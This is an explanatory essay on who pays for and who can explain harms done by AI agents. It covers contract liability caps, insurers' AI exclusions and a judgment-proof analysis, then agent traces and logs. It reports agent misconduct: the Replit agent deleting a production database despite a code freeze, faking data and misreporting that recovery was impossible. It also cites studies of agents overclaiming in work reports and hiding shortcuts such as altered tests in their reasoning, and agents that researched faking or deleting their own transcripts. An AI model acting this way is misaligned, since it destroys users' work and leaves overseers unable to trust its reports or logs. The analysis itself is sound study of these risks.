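The law determines whether the shoe shop should pay for the courier firm's deleted bookings, but who bears the loss in practice also depends on the shop's insurance, how much money it has and its contract with its supplier. A larger invented case makes it easier to trace who pays.

A bookkeeping firm rents an AI agent from a vendor for 2,000 euros a month to read and pay its clients' bills. One client, a housing cooperative, has saved 2 million euros for building repairs. The agent sends all of it to a company with almost the same name as the cooperative's contractor. The company is insolvent, and its creditors take the money before anyone notices.

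### From the client to the vendor

The cooperative is out 2 million euros from the day of the payment until it recovers the money from somebody else, and it still owes its contractor. The bookkeeping firm let the agent pay any amount without a second check, so the cooperative has a good case against the firm for carelessness. But a lawsuit could take years, and the repairs have to wait.

The firm would then seek compensation from the vendor, but their contract would probably cap the vendor's liability, however large the loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its models, limit each side's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". They also rule out compensation for lost profits, revenue and data, so a company whose agent deleted its database might not recover even that amount. Anthropic provides the service "as is"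 and makes customers responsible for deciding where a human should review the model's output.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement is similar. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation but otherwise provides them "as is", and it caps liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits, and many legal systems refuse to enforce a cap on liability for deliberate wrongdoing. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record from the terms archive ConductAtlas, shows that the version dated 1 January 2026 still has the twelve-month cap.

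If the vendor uses the same clause, the bookkeeping firm can recover at most 24,000 euros, or 1.2 per cent of the loss. The firm may recover nothing, because it must first show that the vendor did something wrong, and a vendor that sells its product "as is" makes few promises that it could be held to.

The cap does not bind the cooperative, which never signed the vendor's contract. It could sue the vendor directly, or the company whose model the agent runs on. But its loss, like the courier firm's, is purely financial, so the European product liability rules do not cover it. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for such losses in negligence claims between strangers.

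Even if a claim against the model's developer succeeds, one of the developer's customers might have to pay for it. OpenAI's agreement requires business customers to reimburse it for outsiders' claims related to applications they have built, and the cap does not limit this obligation. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering claims about data the customer provided or about uses that broke Anthropic's rules. Both companies protect their customers against intellectual property claims, but that protection does not cover a misdirected payment.

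### What the insurer pays

The bookkeeping firm has professional liability insurance, which pays when the firm's bad work costs a client money. Whether the policy covers the agent's mistake depends on wording that insurers began to change in 2025.

That year, the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an AI exclusion it called "absolute" for several kinds of liability policy. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion as applying to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Ross (2026) of S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG and Great American also asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims.

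The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that American insurers can adopt. From January 2026, it offered three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation. Its *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, so an agent built on a language model fits the definition. The exclusions would matter to a business whose agent published falsehoods like those in the Munich case against Google. They make no difference to the cooperative, because a general liability policy would not normally cover its kind of loss.

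*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) reports a clause in use that poses a greater risk to the bookkeeping firm. It removes cover for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI that the insured used or allegedly used. The insurer would not have to show that the agent caused the loss. The clause also excludes defence costs, so the firm would have to pay its own lawyers.

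It is unclear how many policies contain such clauses. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard exclusions, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but said that no leading court case had yet tested the wording. LaPorte (2026), in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, writes that insurers have won approval for AI exclusions in all 50 US states. Approval lets insurers use the exclusions but doesn't show that they have added them to any policies.

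Many policies do not mention AI, so they neither include nor exclude the risk. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), describes insurers' exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports its main finding that more than 90 per cent of that exposure may lie in conventional policies not designed for AI.

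AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if companies distrust the policies they have. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the co-authors, and both companies benefit if customers can insure the losses that the liability caps leave them with. Some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The 90 per cent figure is also only a share, so it would matter little to an insurer if the total exposure were small. Policies like the bookkeeping firm's may already be starting to address AI explicitly. Rosanes cites research by the insurance broker Willis which found that, during 2025, professional liability insurers moved towards either expressly covering AI or excluding it completely.

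A silent policy is much better for the firm than one with an exclusion. American courts usually interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it, so the firm would have a fair chance of making its insurer pay. But the firm might still have to pay for a long dispute with its insurer while defending itself against the cooperative's lawsuit.

The firm might also have cyber insurance. In August 2026, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing and adapting their policy wording. Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing language applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said losses still fall within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

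Most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in, but nobody attacked the bookkeeping firm, and its agent used access that the firm had deliberately given it. Some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent that is working as designed, and some were discussing exclusions for it. Rosanes points out in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that standard policies often pay when criminals use AI against a company, but exclude or fail to address harm that the company's own AI does to others.

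### Dividing the two million

Suppose the cooperative wins in full, the vendor pays up to its cap, and the firm's professional policy contains the broad AI exclusion. The firm is a limited company worth 500,000 euros with no other debts. Limited liability means its owners can lose what they put into the company but not their houses or savings. Legal costs aside, the firm hands over everything it has and closes.

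The vendor pays 24,000 euros, the insurer nothing and the firm 500,000. The cooperative gets 524,000 euros and never recovers the other 1,476,000, although it won its case and had no say in how the agent worked. The table shows how the result changes with the insurance, the contract and the firm's wealth.

| Circumstances | Vendor | Insurer | Bookkeeping firm | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
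| AI exclusion, firm worth 500,000 | 24,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 1,476,000 |
| AI exclusion, firm worth 5 million | 24,000 | 0 | 1,976,000 | 0 |
| No exclusion, policy pays up to 2 million | 24,000 | 1,976,000 | 0 | 0 |
| AI exclusion, no cap, vendor fully at fault | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cooperative fares worst in the first row, which requires only an ordinary cap, an exclusion already in use and a small firm. Exposure there falls mainly on the cooperative, which had no authority over the agent. The firm could have set a payment limit and the vendor could have built one into the product, but the cooperative probably didn't know that an agent was paying its bills.

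### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay all that a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party takes too little care even if the law holds it fully liable. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. This weakens the deterrence that judges and scholars have offered as a reason for making employers pay.

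In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A party with assets *y* that are smaller than *L*, no insurance and no particular dislike of risk in effect minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's owners can check payments themselves and put a value in euros on the time this takes. The last three columns show their expected yearly cost under strict liability. Each figure is the value of their time plus the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by what the firm can lose.

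| Check on large payments | Value of owners' time | Yearly chance of losing 2 million | Cost if the firm has 500,000 | Cost if it has 1 million | Cost if it has 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| An owner approves each one | 8,000 | 1% | 13,000 | 18,000 | 28,000 |
| An owner also phones the recipient | 15,000 | 0.5% | 17,500 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

A firm with 2 million euros makes the phone calls, which is also best for everyone combined. A firm with 1 million relies on approval alone. For a firm with 500,000 euros, checking nothing is cheapest, because clients would bear three quarters of any loss.

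Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence law, where a party that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court regarded the phone call as reasonable care, the firm with 1 million euros would start phoning, because it could avoid all liability for 15,000 euros' worth of time. The poorest firm would still check nothing. This counts against simply making liability for AI agents stricter, at least for small deployers. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when precautions require money rather than effort.

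A liability cap has a similar effect on a company that could easily pay. The vendor would owe the bookkeeping firm at most 24,000 euros. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophic mistake that is the vendor's fault, the vendor's expected liability to this customer is 480 euros a year, compared with 40,000 without the cap. The vendor still has reasons to improve the agent, since customers leave products that lose their money, but the prospect of paying compensation adds very little.

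Parties that cannot pay are also less inclined to buy insurance. Without any checks, a fair premium for the whole 2 million euros would be 40,000 euros a year. The firm with 500,000 euros would spend 30,000 of that to cover losses that would otherwise fall on its clients.

If the firm does buy insurance, the effect on its behaviour depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that knew how the firm checked its payments could charge 40,000, 20,000 or 10,000 euros for the three levels of care. With the owners' time added, the totals match the last column of the table, so even the poorest firm would make the calls. If the insurer cannot observe the checks, the premium is the same whether or not the firm makes them, and the owners save 15,000 euros' worth of time by not checking.

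An insurer could easily verify a payment limit in the agent's settings, but would find it much harder to know whether the owner reads invoices before approving them. In Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary says that agents leave thin audit trails and do not behave the same way every time, which makes the risk difficult to price.

Lawmakers could require anyone who deploys agents with access to other people's money to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both requirements can lead businesses to take more care, but may also keep out poorer businesses whose activities would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance may be the worse remedy if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

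### Losses that nobody claims

Much of the harm from AI agents never leads to a legal claim. The cooperative's treasurer may spend evenings with lawyers for months, and its elderly members may worry about whether they can stay in their homes. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for worry alone, and a volunteer's time is hard to value in money. After the PocketOS deletion, people who had come to collect rental cars had to wait while staff looked for their bookings, but few would think of suing over a lost hour.

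People may also bear a loss because it is too small to be worth claiming. Suppose a shopping agent overcharges 10,000 people by 20 euros each. The total is 200,000 euros, but the time and fees needed for a claim would be worth more than 20 euros to each person, so the company responsible can expect to pay almost nothing. Jake Moffatt did pursue Air Canada for a few hundred dollars, but he had to go to a tribunal to get the money.

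A group lawsuit can make small claims worthwhile, but contracts often prevent one. Businesses that accept Anthropic's commercial terms agree to let a private arbitrator decide disputes instead of a court, and give up the right to join a class action as far as the law allows. Anthropic caps its liability to consumers at 100 dollars or six months' payments, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas. If an agent booked the wrong flight for 900 dollars, a customer who pays 20 dollars a month could recover at most 120 dollars from Anthropic, unless consumer law gave her more.

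Sometimes there is no obvious party to sue. Li mentions Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run on their own computer, deleted her inbox. No shop or employer had deployed the agent for her, and a lost inbox has no market price.

### The case for leaving it to contracts and insurance

A defender of liability caps can reply that they are part of the price. Anthropic's terms describe its limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain". If the bookkeeping firm's vendor accepted unlimited liability for a 2 per cent chance of losing 2 million euros, it would have to add 40,000 euros a year to the 24,000 it charges now. A customer that only drafts emails with the same agent would not want to share that cost. On this view, the bookkeeping firm should bear the risk because it can manage it most cheaply. The firm knows how much money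 it lets the agent move, and it can set a limit, insure the rest or have a person handle the largest payments.

Firms can also negotiate. Dubose and Van Houten's law firm, Haynes Boone, tells policyholders that an AI exclusion may be negotiable like any other term. McMullin thinks some insurers will keep covering AI for an additional premium, because a policy is unattractive if it excludes something nearly every business uses. Lam argues that exclusions help the market, since an underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure a company at all.

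Munich Re, AXA XL and the start-up Armilla already sell dedicated cover for some AI risks, such as false outputs and underperforming models. Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's of London, offers a quote within an hour, based on the customer's business, its use of AI and the model behind it. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor raised 10 million dollars in October 2026 and plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. If this works, the insurer would see how careful its customer is, which Shavell's model requires for insurance to improve care.

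This argument is persuasive for a large bank that negotiates with a large AI company, but weaker for a small firm that clicks "I agree" and does not read its insurance renewal. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked their cover. Checking may not be enough, because, as the law firm Fenwick notes, insurers can narrow cover through definitions or application questions instead of a single clause labelled "AI exclusion".

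Insurers also need data to set prices, and they have little history of claims involving agents. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' accidents. But thousands of agents may depend on the same model, and one fault could affect all of them in the same week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a scenario, not a forecast, with about $100 billion in direct losses. The paper suggests that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring.

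Even a perfectly priced contract between the firm and the vendor would not protect the cooperative. The vendor charges less because of the cap, the insurer charges less because of the exclusion, and the firm keeps both savings while its client bears most of the risk. The cooperative could protect itself by asking whether software makes the payments, and whether the firm's insurance covers that, before it hands over 2 million euros. A consumer who deals with a company's agent for five minutes is unlikely to ask, and would have little power to change the company's arrangements.

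## Who can explain what the agent did?

The housing cooperative that lost 2 million euros will want an explanation as well as its money. It could ask the bookkeeping firm what the agent did, why the agent paid the wrong company, and why the firm let software move that much without a second check. These three explanations rest on different evidence, and the firm may be able to give only the last one without help.

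### Trace, cause and justification

The trace records what happened. Here it might show that the agent opened an invoice at 14:02, searched a list of payees, found two companies with almost identical names and paid the second. Whoever runs the software can supply the trace if they stored it.

The cause is whatever made the system act as it did. The agent may have confused the two similar names, or it may have picked the second company because it came last in the list. An investigator can test this by replaying the invoice and changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent pays the wrong company in 30 of 100 replays. If it still does so 30 times when that company has a very different name, but only once when the two entries swap places, the order of the list mattered and the names did not. Replays require the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools, so the investigator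 usually depends on the vendor or the model's developer. Only the developer can look for what in the training made the model favour the last entry.

The justification is the reason it was acceptable to let the agent act. It concerns the firm's decision, months before the payment, to give the agent access to the account without setting a limit. The agent took no part in that decision. A model could write a persuasive defence of it, but somebody at the firm would have to adopt the defence, answer the cooperative's questions and face the consequences if a court rejected it, because only a person or an organisation can do those things.

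A model's justifications also change with its training. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of three models on everyday social rules, either as people had written them or inverted, and then gave the models 100 moral dilemmas, including some in which an assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. Models trained on the inverted rules tended to defend their choices with self-interest instead of safety, though changing their standing instructions could override this. Auditors can still trace such reasons back to the training data, so the reasons are evidence about the people who trained and instructed the model, and those people are the ones who need to justify their choices.

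### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent gave its user a trace, a cause and an apology, but got an important fact wrong. Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business software companies. He was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from a user's descriptions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) recounts the episode through his posts. On 17 July, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had already been charged more than 600 dollars on top of his 25-dollar monthly plan. The next day, he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports.

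Then the agent deleted the app's production database, which, according to SaaStr, held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was not to change anything without his permission. SaaStr writes that he had warned it eleven times in capital letters not to change code. The Register seems to connect those warnings with a different offence, creating a database of 4,000 fictional people.

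When Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, Tom's Hardware reported. Fortune (2025) quotes it calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because Replit's rollback did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version.

Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim that a rollback would not work, but on 19 July he posted that it had worked after all. According to Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr describes the agent's claim as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A model that lacked this documentation and wrote something plausible instead would make the same false statement without any plan to deceive.

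The agent's statements stand up unevenly against the other evidence:

| What the agent wrote | What else is known |
|---|---|
| It deleted production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| It had no permission | Lemkin says he had ordered a freeze |
| It panicked when database queries came back empty | A replay could test whether empty results set off the deletion, but "panicked" adds nothing that a log could confirm |
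| It destroyed "months of work" | SaaStr describes nine days of building |
| Nobody could restore the data | The rollback worked |

Even after the agent's confession, Masad promised Lemkin a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", along with a refund, NDTV reported. Replit also announced changes, the most important of which separated the development database from the one with live data. SaaStr says its team had never imagined that the two were the same. The shared database allowed a mistake during development to destroy live records and, unlike the agent's panic, was a problem Replit could fix.

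Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge what the agent told him. If he had kept believing it, he might have lost data that he was able to restore.

### Why a fluent confession is weak evidence of cause

An agent that has just deleted a database usually still has its recent commands in its context, the text the model works from. It can therefore report correctly that it sent a delete command, and anyone with the log can check. Why it sent the command is harder to establish. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces an explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it reached the earlier one. It adds that models may also offer coherent but misleading reasons out of sycophancy, the tendency to give users what they seem to want. An angry user who demands to know why an agent ignored his orders is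 already suggesting an explanation, and the agent may agree with it even if it is wrong.

People also invent reasons without knowing it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another, but those reasons had not driven their choice. Courts still listen to human witnesses, partly because witnesses remember the event and can be punished for lying, whereas a model asked about its motives has the text of the conversation and faces no punishment for lying.

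Investigators can easily test an agent's confession by asking again in different words. If the agent writes "I panicked" in reply to an accusation, but "I mistook this for the test database" in reply to a neutral question, its answers depend on how the question is worded, and neither should be treated as strong evidence. Matching answers would be weak support at best, since a model can repeat the same wrong guess. The written confession after the PocketOS deletion should be treated with the same caution.

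### What agents leave out of their reports

Most agents' accounts are less dramatic than Replit's. A coding agent finishes a job and writes a summary, and a developer reads the summary instead of the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with logs across 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader who had only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

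Any summary leaves things out, so those figures alone do not show a serious problem. But summaries of sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete than the rest, so a developer could not rely on extra detail where it mattered. The summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its work departed from that plan. The developer should therefore look at the log when, for example, an agent set out to run ten tests and gave up after four.

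*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested the problem with tasks that required agents to read a set of files. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The experimenters had planted defects in the material, and agents that overclaimed were more likely to miss them than agents that opened every file.

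*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. One agent had reported fixing the way a database was set up, although its code discarded every instruction meant for the database. Reading the code is enough to confirm that this report was false. Without such a check, a concession is weak evidence that the claim was wrong, because a sycophantic model might also concede to a mistaken user.

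### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes before the action, it looks like better evidence than a confession written afterwards. Researchers test it by adding a misleading clue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a multiple-choice question. When the model adopts the wrong answer that the clue suggests, they check whether its reasoning mentions the clue.

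In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer, doing so in 35.5 per cent of cases.

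These rates concern the reasoning, but users often see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

| Where the hint appears | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

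DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most candid reasoning in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5 per cent of cases. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained a word connected with the hint. Someone who can read only the answer therefore knows much less than someone who has the full trace.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A search for words such as "source" or "pattern" will catch some innocent uses and miss paraphrases, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Quiz questions also differ from an agent's work. A model may know the answer to a quiz question before it writes any reasoning, whereas an agent that repairs software over several hours may need its written reasoning to do the job. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026)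 cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, and other research in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of a heart patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Other models then had to predict the first model's judgement on a slightly different profile, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

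(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their own explanations also raised accuracy more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks, which counts against treating its explanations as pure invention.

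But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. The explanation sounded like a principle, and the first case alone would not have shown that it was misleading.

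Another method is to ask the model what change to a case would have altered its decision, then make that change and see whether it does. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who earns 20,000 euros, and its answer is that it would have agreed at 500,000. That may be true, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tended to give trivial answers like this, and that asking for the smallest change made their answers less accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models did better, but one way of prompting them made their explanations look more like human reasons and less faithful. A company that tunes its agent to give convincing explanations could therefore make them worse as evidence.

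### How training can hide a shortcut

Developers can damage a model's written reasoning by accident. During training, a model is rewarded for solving tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work, such as altering a test so that it passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

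The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any released model. During it, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

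If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, warns that such training can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest error, and that later models may inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected reasoning. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its own risk assessment. A customer who reads an agent's reasoning after an accident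 cannot tell whether the agent was trained in a similar way.

### What companies want to know

Companies that deploy agents have more basic gaps in their knowledge. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. Of the executives, 80.2 per cent rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1 per cent said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their paper ends with a prototype product that would meet some of these needs. The survey measures what executives say they want, which may differ from what they would pay for.

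According to the interviews, some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training, and no list of the agents or their owners. The interviewees wanted that list first. They also wanted a map of which agents and tools each agent can reach, because a company's agent may pass a task to an outside agent that passes it on again. Even with a complete log, nobody can justify an agent's access if its owner is unknown.

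Interviewees also asked for a record of the permissions an agent had when it acted. An agent often runs with the access of the person who built it. One interviewee from healthcare said a colleague without permission to see patient records could see them through an agent built by someone with that permission. A log of only the colleague's question and the agent's answer would not show the mistake.

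Interviewees preferred "decision traces", which include the model's reasoning and tool calls, to plain logs of inputs and outputs. One called them a "gold-mine" for finding faults. Young's results suggest treating the reasoning and the tool calls differently. The tool calls are good evidence of what the agent did if a separate system recorded them. The reasoning is a useful clue to why the agent did it, but should be checked with a replay.

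### Who holds the traces

In the bookkeeping case, no single party has the whole trace. The bank has the transfer, the firm has the invoice and the agent's settings, and the vendor has the searches and tool calls. The company that runs the model may be the only one that stores the raw reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

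A vendor may also refuse because its traces could reveal trade secrets, other customers' data, or evidence that the vendor knew about the fault. An accurate trace could make the vendor lose a lawsuit, and the vendor often faces no penalty if the trace is missing. Workday, for example, was able to withhold its bias tests from the applicants who sued it because its lawyers had commissioned the tests. The firm using the agent could have negotiated a right to copies of the agent's traces before it signed the contract, when the vendor still wanted its business.

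Outside investigators also depend on the holder of the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the conditions under which METR investigated the Hugging Face hack. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and OpenAI chose the range of dates they could examine. The first visit was to last two days. After the researchers' second report pointed out that their material was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It says the wider access made the report much stronger, but OpenAI could have stopped at the first set, which would have left the public with a weaker account.

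The same investigation found that the agents had extensively researched how they might fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had built working prototypes for faking tool calls. An operator should therefore keep an agent's logs in a system that the agent cannot write to.

### When the injured person cannot explain

Courts faced this difficulty long before software existed. In 1863, an English court heard the case of Byrne, who was hit by a barrel of flour as he walked past a dealer's premises in Liverpool. He could not say why it had fallen. The judges held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless, so the dealer had to answer the claim. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It usually requires an accident of a kind that seldom happens without negligence, a cause under the defendant's exclusive control, and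 a victim who did not contribute to the accident.

Exclusive control was the problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1944. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with pain near his shoulder, which developed into paralysis and muscle wasting. Several doctors and nurses had looked after him while he was unconscious, and he could not tell which of them had injured him, or how. The defendants argued that this defeated his claim. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments could be called on to explain what they had done. At the second trial, those present at the time testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The trial court found against all the defendants, and an appeal court upheld the result in 1949.

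The rule puts pressure on the people who have the evidence, who might otherwise all keep quiet. It can also make an innocent nurse pay damages because she has no information to give. Partly for that reason, later courts have been reluctant to extend it far beyond unconscious patients, to whom the whole team owed a duty of care.

The cooperative resembles Ybarra in one respect, since it knew nothing of what happened while others controlled its money. A court that followed *Ybarra* could require both the firm and the vendor to explain what happened. But the cooperative would first have to show that such payments rarely go wrong unless someone is careless. Few judges know how often a well-supervised agent pays the wrong company, so most could not rely on common experience as they can with barrels. The cooperative would do better to rely on the missing payment limit, which it can criticise without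 knowing anything about the model.

### The European rules on evidence and logs

The EU's new Product Liability Directive turns a similar idea into fixed rules for defective products. Suppose an agent that manages a family's heating switches it off during a frost, and the pipes burst and flood the house. The family can see on a phone that the heating went off, but the maker has the trace of what the agent did.

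- If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.
- If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
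- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If the family has the evidence but still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, it need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It has a strong reason to produce a good trace, because it may lose the case if it discloses nothing. But a maker that never stored a trace cannot disclose one, so the family would need one of the other presumptions.

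Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, the family cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. In 2022, the European Commission proposed related rules on disclosure for negligence claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

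To ensure that a trace exists, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Lawmakers originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In 2026, they agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

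Software like Workday's would fall under the first date. The shoe shop's refund agent and most coding agents are not on the list, so the Act does not require anyone to keep their logs. Even for high-risk systems, six months is short compared with the three years an injured person generally has to sue under the Product Liability Directive, counted from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. By the time she sues, a company may lawfully have deleted the log she needs.

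For most of the listed uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision seriously affects them. If an employer rejected an applicant with the help of such software, she could ask what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer must answer, even if only the software's vendor knows how it scored her.

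## How do people behave when one decides, another pays and a third must explain?

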